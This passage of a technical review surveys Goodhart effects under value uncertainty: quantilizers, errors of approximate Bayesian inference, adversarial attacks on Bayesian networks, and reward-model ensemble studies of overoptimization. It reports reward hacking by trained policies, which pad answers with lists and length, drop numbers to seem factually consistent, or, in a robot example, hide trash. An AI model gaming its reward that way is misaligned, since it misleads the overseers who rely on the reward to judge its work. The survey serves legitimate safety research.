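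The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability that an agent who understands its environment can bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The formula uses the attainability of the most attainable outcome. If each outcome is rarely attainable, the designers have to describe a great many good ones so that the agent can usually reach one.

The theorem has demanding assumptions. The designers fix the reward before the agent learns about its environment. The true reward of each outcome is independent of every other outcome's reward, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about similar ones. The rewards are also independent of which outcomes the agent can reach.

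The size of the bound depends heavily on how rare good outcomes are. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the baseline for optimizing an unrelated goal, including an allowance for its spread, is 0.01. The second factor is then about 2.3 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the designers need at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure because they think specifying a single outcome, a complete record of what a coding agent will observe, might take terabytes. That figure applies to the bound only if good outcomes are so rare that identifying one takes nearly as much information as writing it out in full.

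They also prove a version in which outcomes in the same group have the same reward, so that the agent can generalize within a group. They argue that this doesn't help much, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In their example, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. But a capable agent may almost always be able to attain *some* outcome in a large group such as "the electricity stays on", even if it can't attain all of them. The attainability of the group would then be close to 1, and the bound would be much smaller.

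The theorem is compatible with the proof that an agent with correct beliefs never does worse on average than doing nothing, because the agents in the two results learn from different information. Marklund and colleagues show that the theorem's bound applies even to an agent that replaces its proxy with the average true reward given that proxy, which looks like the Bayesian remedy. Suppose 1% of outcomes are good, but 90% of untrained policies lead to good outcomes, much as an untrained robot falls over and does no harm. The designers' message raises the probability that certain outcomes are good from 1% to 2%. An agent that learns only from this message aims for those outcomes and gets a good result 2% of the time, while a random policy would get one 90% of the time.

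A fully Bayesian agent wouldn't make this mistake. Once it knew where each policy led, it would infer that the outcomes of untrained policies were probably good, and on average it would never do worse than such a policy. The agent in the theorem learns about its environment but doesn't use what it learns to update its beliefs about what is good. Marklund and colleagues recognize that an agent could learn its designers' wishes from the environment, and they suggest continually updating the reward as one remedy.

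Their other remedy is to start the agent from the best policies available to an agent that knows nothing, and penalize it for moving away from them, so that it moves only as far as the gain in proxy reward justifies. However few bits the designers send, some proxy and some strength of optimization will do better than the starting policies, as long as those policies aren't always equally good. But the proof shows only that such a proxy exists and that a small enough amount of optimization helps. It doesn't give designers a way to find the point at which more optimization begins to do harm.

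### Quantilizers

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where further optimization becomes harmful. Training never achieves its objective exactly, and the objective never captures exactly what the developers want. Without a mathematical description of these gaps, developers can't tell which ones would lead to disaster under strong optimization. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimization. But without that description, it is also hard to decide where the limit should be.

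One kind of limit is a quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It samples at random from the best-scoring fraction q of actions instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Which actions count as the best 1%, for example, depends on a starting distribution over actions, such as the plans a careful person might propose.

Sampling from the top-scoring fraction q of a starting distribution multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q. So if one plan in a million from that distribution is a hidden disaster, a quantilizer that samples from the top 1% will choose a disaster at most one time in 10,000. This bound holds even if every disaster has a perfect score, in which case a maximizer would choose one. To calculate the bound, designers only need to know how common disasters are in the starting distribution, not which plans are disasters or why the scores are wrong.

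Suppose ordinary plans have true values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent ranks them correctly, but it gives its highest scores to disasters worth −10,000. The average result then depends on how selective the quantilizer is.

| Fraction sampled (q) | Average value if one plan in a million is a disaster | Average value if one in 100 million is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0.49 | 0.50 |
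| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | −0.005 | 0.985 |
| 0.001 | −9.0 | 0.90 |

In the first case the best fraction is about 0.14, and in the second it is about 0.014. If disasters are a hundred times rarer, the agent can be ten times as selective. Demski finds this property appealing: the more certain the agent is about its goal, the more optimization it can safely apply. It contributes to his intuition that an agent that represents its uncertainty as a mixture should optimize only a limited amount, unless the mixture is perfectly accurate. He also notes that quantilizers' randomness helps against adversaries, but he doesn't claim that they are the final solution.

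An agent with a correct posterior doesn't need a quantilizer, because it would already know that the highest-scoring plans might be disastrous and would choose one that scores just below them. A quantilizer gives up some value to protect against an incorrect posterior. Unlike a worst-case rule, it still uses the agent's scores to rank plans.

The AI Safety Camp team simulated an agent with imperfect beliefs choosing between safe actions, whose true value the proxy tracked, and unsafe actions, whose true value it barely tracked. An agent with ideal beliefs could tell them apart. With estimated beliefs, the unsafe actions still caused a Goodhart effect, so the team considered softer optimization as a way to cope with an imperfect prior, but it hadn't finished testing whether this does better in practice. It also found that when actions vary in many dimensions, almost all of the top fraction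 from which a quantilizer picks can lie close to the fraction's edge. The quantilizer then nearly always picks an action that only just qualifies, though the team wasn't sure that real choices have this structure.

A quantilizer's protection depends on its starting distribution. If it samples from careful people's plans, which seldom include anything irreversible, it will seldom do anything irreversible, but it will also seldom find a plan that people would never have thought of. If one plan in a thousand is a disaster, sampling from the top 1% could raise the risk to one in ten. Risk also builds up over repeated choices, so a quantilizer with a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster each time has almost a 10% chance of at least one disaster in a thousand independent choices.

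## Errors of approximate Bayesian inference

Even with a correct prior and likelihood, an agent must still compute the posterior and average over it. In Armstrong's example, humans care about 100 of 1,000 candidate variables, so there are about 10^140 possible sets. While all the sets are equally probable, a simple formula gives the averages. Once evidence favors some sets over others, that formula no longer applies, and no computer can go through the sets one by one. Enumeration is also impossible when the hypotheses are neural networks, each with different values for many thousands of weights. Real systems therefore approximate the posterior, and each method introduces its own kind of error.

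### Four ways to approximate a posterior

Variational inference takes a simple kind of distribution, often a bell curve, and adjusts it to be as close as possible to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is a form of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that heavily penalizes putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly penalizes leaving out something the posterior includes. Suppose the posterior has two well-separated humps, one for A with probability 0.9 and one for B with probability 0.1. The best-fitting bell curve covers A's hump and leaves out B's, at a divergence of only ln(1/0.9), or about 0.11. The agent then values Build at 10 instead of 4. If the posterior gave B a probability of 0.4, Build would be worth −14, and the agent would still value it at 10.

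Mean-field variational inference, a common approximation, treats all the unknown quantities as independent. If two quantities each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, it gets their averages right but gives each a standard deviation of 0.44. An agent that relies on it will underestimate the probability of extreme outcomes.

The Laplace approximation finds the highest point of the posterior and fits a bell curve there, with a width that depends on how sharply the posterior falls away. But the highest point may have little of the probability around it. A narrow hump with 30% of the probability is about four times as high as a hump that is ten times wider and has the other 70%, so the method gives the narrow hump all the weight.

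Sampling methods draw hypotheses at random, aim to draw each in proportion to its posterior probability, and average over the draws. For neural networks, the standard of accuracy is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which becomes exact as the number of draws grows. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, note that it is practical only up to a few hundred thousand weights. With few draws, the errors are large. If B has a probability of 0.1 and the agent draws ten hypotheses, it will miss B 35% of the time and value Build at 10. Another 26% of the time it will draw B at least twice, value Build at −2 or less, and wrongly hold. Samplers usually move from one hypothesis to a nearby one, so a run can also get stuck on one peak of the posterior. The posteriors of neural networks typically have many peaks, according to *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification*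 (2025).

An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train from different random starting points, using disagreement among them as a measure of uncertainty. Each network usually counts equally, whatever its posterior probability. Even if five networks were independent draws from the true posterior, a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1 would be missing from the ensemble 59% of the time. The networks also learn from the same data, so they may all make the same mistake.

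### How the largest error grows

Suppose an agent's estimates of expected value contain independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation s. The chance that one error exceeds t × s falls roughly as e^(−t²/2), so about n × e^(−t²/2) of n actions will have errors larger than that. This number drops to one when t is √(2 ln n), so the largest error is roughly s × √(2 ln n). This formula slightly overestimates the exact average of the largest error.

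| Number of actions | √(2 ln n) | Average largest error, in units of s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 6.4 | 6.1 |

This growth is slow, and real differences between actions limit the harm. Suppose the correct expected values of a million plans vary with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the plan with the highest estimate is worth only about 0.02 less than the best plan. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the chosen plan is worth 1.4 less, and the agent expects twice the value it gets.

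A single error in the weights of the hypotheses doesn't grow this way. If the agent gives B a probability of 0.08 instead of 0.1, it overestimates Build by 0.02 × 60 = 1.2. It would overestimate each of a million plans like Build by the same 1.2, so comparing more of them doesn't increase the error. The error is larger only for plans with a wider gap between their values under A and B, which is why the loss bounds depend on the range of utilities.

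A programming detail can determine whether an approximation produces one shared error or many independent ones. Suppose the agent compares the careful version, worth 9 under A and 0 under B, with a million plans just like Build. The careful version has an expected value of 8.1, and each of the others has 4. If the agent draws 100 fresh hypotheses for every plan, about 27 of the million plans will by chance get no draws of B. The agent values those at 10, picks one and gives up 4.1 in expected value. If it instead draws 100 hypotheses once and uses them for every plan, it chooses wrongly only when B turns up at most once, which happens about three times in 10,000 regardless of the number of plans.

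Evaluating every plan on the same draws helps less when plans go wrong under different hypotheses. Suppose each of 1,000 variables has a 1% chance of mattering to humans, independently of the others, and each plan ruins one variable. About 370 of the variables will not matter in any of 100 shared draws. Plans that ruin those variables will look harmless, and a wide search will find the most profitable of them.

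This can happen even if the agent never lists its options. According to Arbital's page on Goodhart's curse, gradient ascent, which improves a plan through small steps that raise its estimated value, also follows upward errors in the estimate. The page lists four things that could make a wide search safe: a good prior together with knowledge of how noisy the estimates are, very precise estimates, errors that are mostly shared across options, or a best option that leads the others by more than the size of the errors.

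### Accurate on average, wrong about the choice

Developers usually check a system's estimates against results on a sample of cases. Even when the two match closely, the test may show little about how accurate the estimate is for the plan the agent will choose.

Suppose an agent estimates the expected values of a million plans. Of these, 999,000 resemble plans people have already judged, and the agent's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 1,000 are unfamiliar, and its errors on them have a standard deviation of 3. In both groups, the correct expected values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors average zero. The root-mean-square error across all the plans is only 0.14, and a test on 500 random plans would have a 61% chance of including no unfamiliar plan.

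The highest estimate will be about 4.9 among the familiar plans and about 10.2 among the unfamiliar ones. So the agent picks an unfamiliar plan, expects 10.2 and gets 1.0 on average. The best-looking familiar plan would have given it 4.8. Unfamiliar plans make up a thousandth of the options and barely affect an average over all of them.

### Attacks on Bayesian neural networks

Researchers can test this kind of search on image classifiers. An attacker looks for a small change to an image's pixels that makes a network give the wrong label, usually by following the gradient of the network's error. A commenter on Arbital's page compares this with an AI system that adjusts the world until its own estimate of value is high.

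A Bayesian neural network keeps a posterior over its weights and averages the predictions of many networks. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proves that an ideal Bayesian neural network would resist adversarial examples if it met two conditions. It must give the same prediction for inputs that are equivalent in the real world, such as a digit and the same digit shifted sideways, and it must become uncertain quickly as inputs move away from its training data. Any altered image is then either close enough to a known one to get the right label or far enough away that the network gives no confident answer. Gal and Smith stress that they haven't proved that such a network exists.

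They also tested HMC on synthetic digits. An attack that could alter each pixel by up to 0.2 changed the predicted labels of 97% of images for an ordinary network and 32% for the HMC network. Random noise of the same size changed 23% for the HMC network, so the attack was only slightly more effective than noise. Dropout, an approximation that takes less computation and switches off random parts of the network, had "holes", or regions far from the data where it was confident. An ensemble of dropout networks removed some of these holes.

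*On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) gives a different reason to expect resistance. If images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, the data don't determine how a network behaves off that surface. For every network that fits the data perfectly and is vulnerable in one direction, another fits equally well and is vulnerable in the opposite direction. Averaging over the exact posterior cancels these vulnerabilities, so an attacker has no gradient to follow. The proof requires infinitely wide networks and a flat surface. It also covers only the average gradient at points on the surface, so the averaged prediction could still be wrong at nearby points.

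Bortolussi and colleagues reported experiments that supported the theory. Feng and colleagues reran the published code and found numerical faults that had turned many of the gradients the attacks relied on into zeros. Correcting the faults lowered an HMC network's accuracy on handwritten digits under a strong attack from the reported 97% to 2%.

Feng and colleagues then trained their own networks. These are the results for small networks of the same design, before and after a 40-step attack:

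| Data | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | HMC | 99.3% | 0.6% |
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary network | 99.3% | 1.1% |
| Clothing | HMC | 92.3% | 6.7% |
| Clothing | Ordinary network | 92.3% | 8.0% |

Three approximations that need less computation did about as badly. Gal and Smith's attack on HMC was probably weaker than Feng and colleagues' attack, because it followed the gradient of one sampled network at a time, while Feng and colleagues attacked the averaged prediction and allowed larger changes to the pixels.

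Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theory for infinitely wide networks, so an ideal network might still resist attacks. But HMC is the most accurate method available, and its networks failed as completely as ordinary ones, so it's hard to blame the approximation alone. Even a nearly exact posterior can mislead if the prior over weights, which researchers mostly choose for convenience, doesn't make the network uncertain about strange inputs. The belief that Bayesian networks resist attacks persists despite the criticism, and *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* still lists them as less sensitive.

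### Learning from an approximate posterior

An agent that acts repeatedly can correct some errors by observing the results of its actions, but its errors also affect which results it observes. Researchers study this with bandit problems, in which an agent chooses one of several actions each round and sees the reward of that action. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior each round and takes the best action under that hypothesis. With an exact posterior and suitable rewards, its average loss per round shrinks toward zero.

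Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the posterior can keep an agent from learning to choose the better action. Suppose there are two actions and the prior gives a 90% chance that the worse one is better. An approximation can leave out the other 10% and still have a divergence of only 0.11 from the true posterior. The agent then takes the worse action. If its rewards reveal nothing about the difference between the two actions, neither the 90% nor the error changes, so the agent keeps taking the worse action and loses the same amount every round.

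Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalizes omissions, doesn't solve the problem. For any limit ε on that divergence, an approximation within the limit can still choose the worse action in at least a fraction 1 − e^(−ε) of rounds, which is about 9.5% when ε = 0.1.

Phan and colleagues also ran simulations, including one in which the actions had average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 but the prior favored the worse action. Over 100 rounds, averaged across 1,000 runs, the agent lost more reward with a posterior 4.5 times too wide, or one 0.3 times the proper width, than with the exact posterior. With the wide posterior it kept trying both actions for too long, and with the narrow one it mostly stuck with the worse action.

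When the approximate posterior is too narrow, a simple remedy is to choose an action at random occasionally, and less often as time passes. Phan and colleagues prove that this brings the average loss per round back toward zero even when the error in the posterior is large, provided it is the kind that variational inference minimizes. In a simulation with 50 actions and 3,000 rounds, it reduced the losses of both mean-field variational inference and an ensemble of five models, but it didn't help the posterior that was too wide. *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) shows, for a related problem, that a stronger condition on the error preserves the usual guarantee even if the error isn't small.

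These results are encouraging for tasks like choosing advertisements, where a random choice does little harm and the reward is visible. But an agent can't try Build at random to find out whether B is true, and it can't always see what an action was worth under the true values, even afterward.

An approximate Bayesian agent can also do badly because of its prior. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) studied deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns how much reward each action will eventually bring. They sampled networks from a posterior and varied its "temperature". At a temperature of 1 the agent tries to sample from the exact posterior, and at 0 it uses only the best-fitting networks. In theory, a temperature of 1 is best if the prior and likelihood are right, but lower temperatures did better in four simplified Atari games, with 50 runs for each setting.

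Van der Vaart and colleagues then examined the assumptions behind the prior and the likelihood. In networks trained on 18 other tasks, the weights had heavier tails than the normal distribution that most earlier work had assumed. A prior with heavier tails (a "Laplace prior", unrelated to the Laplace approximation) improved the results, and a prior fitted to the trained weights improved them further, almost closing the gap between the two temperatures in three of the games. The usual likelihood, which assumes normally distributed prediction errors, failed a statistical test on all 19 tasks tested. But replacing it with one fitted to the real errors made the agents worse overall, and in one game they learned nothing. The researchers suggest that the fitted likelihood made the networks hard to train.

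When the prior is wrong, a more accurate calculation can give a worse result because it reflects the wrong prior more closely. If an agent improves after its designers simplify its inference, they can't conclude that the simpler posterior is closer to the truth.

### An agent that models its own errors

An agent could correct for such errors by treating its own estimates as noisy readings, as in the Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse. In the example with 1,000 unfamiliar plans, an agent that knew the size of both kinds of error would divide its estimates of unfamiliar plans by ten. The highest estimate would fall from 10.2 to 1.0, so the agent would choose a familiar plan worth 4.8. Its expectation of that plan's value would also be accurate.

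The correction can't restore information the approximation lost. When both standard deviations are 1, the corrected agent expects less but picks the same plan, so it still loses 1.4.

More computation can help if the errors are random. The agent in the Build example could recheck each of the plans that looked best after 100 draws, using 10,000 new draws. Its estimate for a copy of Build would then usually be within 0.4 of the correct value of 4, and it would switch to the careful version. Rechecking does not help with a systematic error. For example, a variational fit that drops B the first time will probably drop it every time.

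The agent must also know how large its errors are for each plan. Suppose it mistakes 50 of the 1,000 unfamiliar plans for familiar ones. The highest estimate among those 50 will average about 7, and the agent won't shrink that estimate. It will choose one of the 50 more than nine times in ten and get about 0.7. A wide search will find such mistakes just as it finds flaws in a prior. The regress that the *AISC team report* describes for beliefs about beliefs therefore applies to calculations too.

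Feng and colleagues tested something close to this. They mixed clean and attacked images in equal numbers and let each network reject the images it was most uncertain about. On their scale, a perfect detector scores 87.5, random rejection scores 50 and the worst possible score is 12.5. Their strongest attack takes 40 steps to change the label and 40 more to lower the network's uncertainty, much as an agent that penalizes uncertain plans searches for plans that look both good and certain. Against this attack on handwritten digits, the three approximations that need less computation scored between 18 and 27, so they were rejecting mostly clean images. HMC scored 60 on the digits, slightly better than random, and 41 on images of clothing.

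Some researchers instead model the attacker. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) builds a posterior from a likelihood that assumes the inputs have been tampered with, and finds that it resists attacks better than the ordinary posterior. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) does something similar for neural networks, using a probability distribution over attacks, and reports resistance even to types of attack absent from training. An agent could likewise assume that it probably overestimates the value of any plan its search selects. It would need a distribution over the errors its search can exploit, and such a distribution is easier to specify for changes to pixels than for plans nobody has thought of.

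## Tests with ensembles of reward models

Developers already train language models to score well on a learned estimate of what people want. Researchers can therefore measure what happens when a system optimizes harder for such an estimate, and whether averaging several estimates helps.

The estimate comes from a reward model, a neural network that scores an answer to a prompt. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and fine-tune it on comparisons in which somebody has picked the better of two answers. They assume that people choose by the Boltzmann rule, called the Bradley–Terry model in this setting. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The result is a single value hypothesis, and a system that optimizes it ignores every other hypothesis that fits the comparisons about as well.

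### Two ways to optimize a reward model

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. This can raise the probability of any answer by at most a factor of n, the same limit as for a quantilizer that samples from the top 1/n of answers.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers. This method has no such limit, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, equal to a weight times the KL divergence between the two models. The best possible policy then multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score / weight) and rescales. If two answers are equally likely at first and their scores differ by 2, the better-scoring answer becomes about 7 times as likely as the other with a weight of 1, and nearly 500 million times as likely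 with a weight of 0.1.

KL divergence also gives a rough measure of optimization pressure. For best-of-n, it is about ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, or 1.8 for the best of 16 answers, 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and 10 for the best of 60,000.

When a model is optimized against a reward model, past some point the reward model's score usually keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. Measuring it directly would be expensive because people would have to judge answers at every level of optimization pressure.

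### The gold-model test

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores represented the true values. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, then optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold score during optimization.

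The gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fit the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how soon it turns down. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain in gold score falls to zero at four times the KL divergence of its peak. If the best of about 150 answers (4 nats) gave the highest gold score, the best of about 24 million would be no better than an answer picked at random. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

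Larger proxies and more comparisons generally gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The drift penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, so Gao and colleagues mostly attribute it to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length, even far past the point where it helps.

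They also used their formula to estimate that splitting the same total drift into k rounds, and training a new reward model on new comparisons for each round, would raise the final gold score by βd ln k. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and they didn't test it.

### The mean, the worst member and a penalty for disagreement

An ensemble of reward models is a crude approximation to a posterior. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed changed only the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They then combined the five scores in three ways:

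- the mean, which is the mixture of five equally probable hypotheses;
- the lowest of the five scores, which is the worst-hypothesis rule;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalizes answers that the models disagree about.

Some invented scores show how the rules differ.

| Answer | Scores from the five models | Mean | Worst member | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
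| Sound answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.8 | 1 | −3.7 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging the models' scores ranks an answer that one model badly overrates above the sound answer, but the two cautious rules do not. All three rules rank the answer that every model overrates above the sound one.

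Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They ran each test both with the gold model's own labels and with 25% of the labels deliberately made wrong, because human annotators agree with each other only about 60–75% of the time.

With correct labels, optimizing the mean prevented overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, at least up to n = 12,500. This was an easy test, since the researchers found it hard to produce overoptimization at all without wrong labels. With 25% wrong labels, the gold score fell at high n under the mean but not under either cautious rule. Even so, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over the average single model, and the mean's answers beat a single model's 57.8% of the time, against 58.3% for the worst-member rule.

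The rules differed more clearly under reinforcement learning. Without a drift penalty, no rule eliminated overoptimization, but the two cautious rules reduced it and ended with higher gold scores than the mean. Adding a small drift penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented overoptimization under the cautious rules. With wrong labels, the mean did best with a weight of 0.1, and a single reward model needed 0.2 to stop the gold score from falling, which lowered its performance considerably. With the smallest proxies, the mean's answers beat a single model's only 50.8% of the time, while the variance penalty's beat them 59% of the time.

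Disagreement among the five models during training partly explains this. With wrong labels, the variance among their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% under a variance penalty. So the policy that optimized the mean moved toward answers that some models scored too high, as the optimizer's curse would suggest.

Coste and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted which reward models would fail. In one set of five, the model with the worst validation loss didn't lead to overoptimization, but some models with better losses did.

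The paper also includes sample answers and presents those from the cautious rules as strong. Asked for the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained with reinforcement learning on a single reward model repeatedly praised the airport as a "major hub". The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a tidy answer that put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is south of Seattle and much closer. The penalty removed the padding, but the training did not ensure that the answer was true.

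### Ensembles that differ in pretraining

Reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model may share its quirks. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text they learned from. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

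The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, holding helpful dialogues, and writing factually consistent news summaries. The first two used human preferences, so there was no gold model. Instead, a larger reward model, fine-tuned on the same kind of data, evaluated the results. Some tests also used the language model PaLM-2 as an evaluator, which was not trained on the preference data.

The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on the Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models disagreed when choosing among many candidates, and two models with different pretraining chose the same summary only 26% of the time. When one of the largest models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88. Models that shared its pretraining but not its fine-tuning gave the same summaries 2.63, and models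 with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Checking against models with the same pretraining would therefore have revealed less than half as much of the overestimate as checking against models with different pretraining.

This is how Demski expected value hypotheses to behave when they fit the same data.

Averaging the scores of several reward models helped, and it helped more when the models differed in pretraining. When one reward model chose the best of 64 summaries, the large evaluator preferred that summary to the starting model's 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% when the choice was based on the mean score of five models with the same pretraining, and to 90% with five models that had different pretraining.

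Reinforcement learning put the ensembles under more pressure. These are the evaluator's scores for the dialogue task with the smallest reward models, where a lower penalty weight allows more drift:

| What the policy optimized | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.05 | Weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 0.64 | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 0.67 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
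| Mean of five, different pretraining | 0.68 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Mean minus standard deviation, different pretraining | 0.64 | 1.34 | 1.70 | 0.64 |

Here, averaging the ensemble's rewards delayed overoptimization but didn't prevent it. The single model did best at a weight of 0.1. The more varied ensemble did best at 0.05, and its score fell much less at lower weights. With the largest reward models, the varied ensemble's score was still rising at 0.01, the lowest weight tested, while the single model's had begun to fall. The varied ensemble may still be overoptimized under more optimization pressure.

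Subtracting the standard deviation worsened results at the lowest weight in the table, whereas Coste and colleagues found the opposite for a similar penalty. In best-of-n sampling, the plain mean also usually ranked at or near the top, although the cautious rules did slightly better for the smaller models on Reddit summaries. So it isn't settled which way of combining the scores is best.

The worst-member rule can depend on arbitrary constants in the scores. The comparisons used for training fix only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for that prompt and fit the data equally well. Suppose one model gives answers X and Y scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 2. X has the higher mean by half a point whatever constants we add. But the worst-member rule selects X if the second model adds 10 to its scores, and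 Y if the first model does. Eisenstein and colleagues dealt with this by adding a training term that pulls scores toward zero. An agent that chooses by the worst case across its value hypotheses faces the same problem, and has no obvious zero to pull their scores toward.

### Errors that every member makes

The ensembles failed most clearly when their members made the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for habits that policies picked up during training even though the preference data barely supported them. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training on the mean reward of an ensemble whose members had different pretraining, the policy gave about half of its answers as lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original. News summaries from policies trained for factual consistency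 got shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with few claims contains few errors.

Policies that optimized individual members showed much the same behaviors. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help in such cases because the members agree, as in the last row of the table of invented scores.

Shared error limits how much averaging an ensemble reduces error. If each member's error has a standard deviation of 1 and any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ, the error of the mean of five members has variance ρ + (1 − ρ)/5.

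| Correlation between members' errors | Typical error of the mean of five | Typical error of the mean of very many | Typical disagreement among members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.32 |

When the members' errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging their estimates hardly reduces the error, however many members the ensemble has. The members' disagreement is about a third of their typical error, so an agent that used it as a measure of uncertainty would be far too confident.

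The members' errors are probably more correlated on the answers a search selects. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate the same way.

Evaluators can share these errors too. Judging the policies with PaLM-2 revealed more overoptimization than judging them with an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Gao and colleagues point out that their gold-model test also can't detect the gap between the labels and what people want, such as when annotators choose an answer that only appears to do what they asked.

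### Larger models and newer penalties

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model test on a larger scale. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, the proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, M, ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, each proxy picked the answer it scored highest out of n, with n up to 8,192. The paper recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached at any n. That peak grew with M, roughly as a constant plus a multiple of the square root of ln M.

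A simplified model explains why the growth is so slow. In it, answers have independent, normally distributed true values, and the agent learns only from comparisons. With 600 comparisons, the agent can compare every pair among 35 answers and so rank them completely. The best of 35 is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, it can rank 775 answers, and the best of those is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, a gain about 50% larger.

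Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the KL divergence grow only as fast as the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Their fit to the data is close, but for the smallest proxies it is no better than a fit that uses ln M without the square root. They also found each peak using the gold score, which a developer with real users can't do. They tested single reward models rather than ensembles, and leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

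Newer methods also use uncertainty during training. The method in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when there is high disagreement either among annotators or among several networks that each predict an action's long-term reward. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than with standard methods in small grid worlds, along with good results on simulated robots, even with noisy annotations. The annotators were also simulated, and the experiments did not involve language models.

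The method assumes that the average error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of the two kinds of disagreement. Shared errors can violate this assumption. Singha gives the example of a cleaning robot that hides trash instead of throwing it away. If every annotator sees a tidy room, they will all rate it highly. The networks all learn from the same ratings, so they may also agree more closely as the robot repeats the trick. A discount based on disagreement would then shrink as the robot came to rely on hiding trash.

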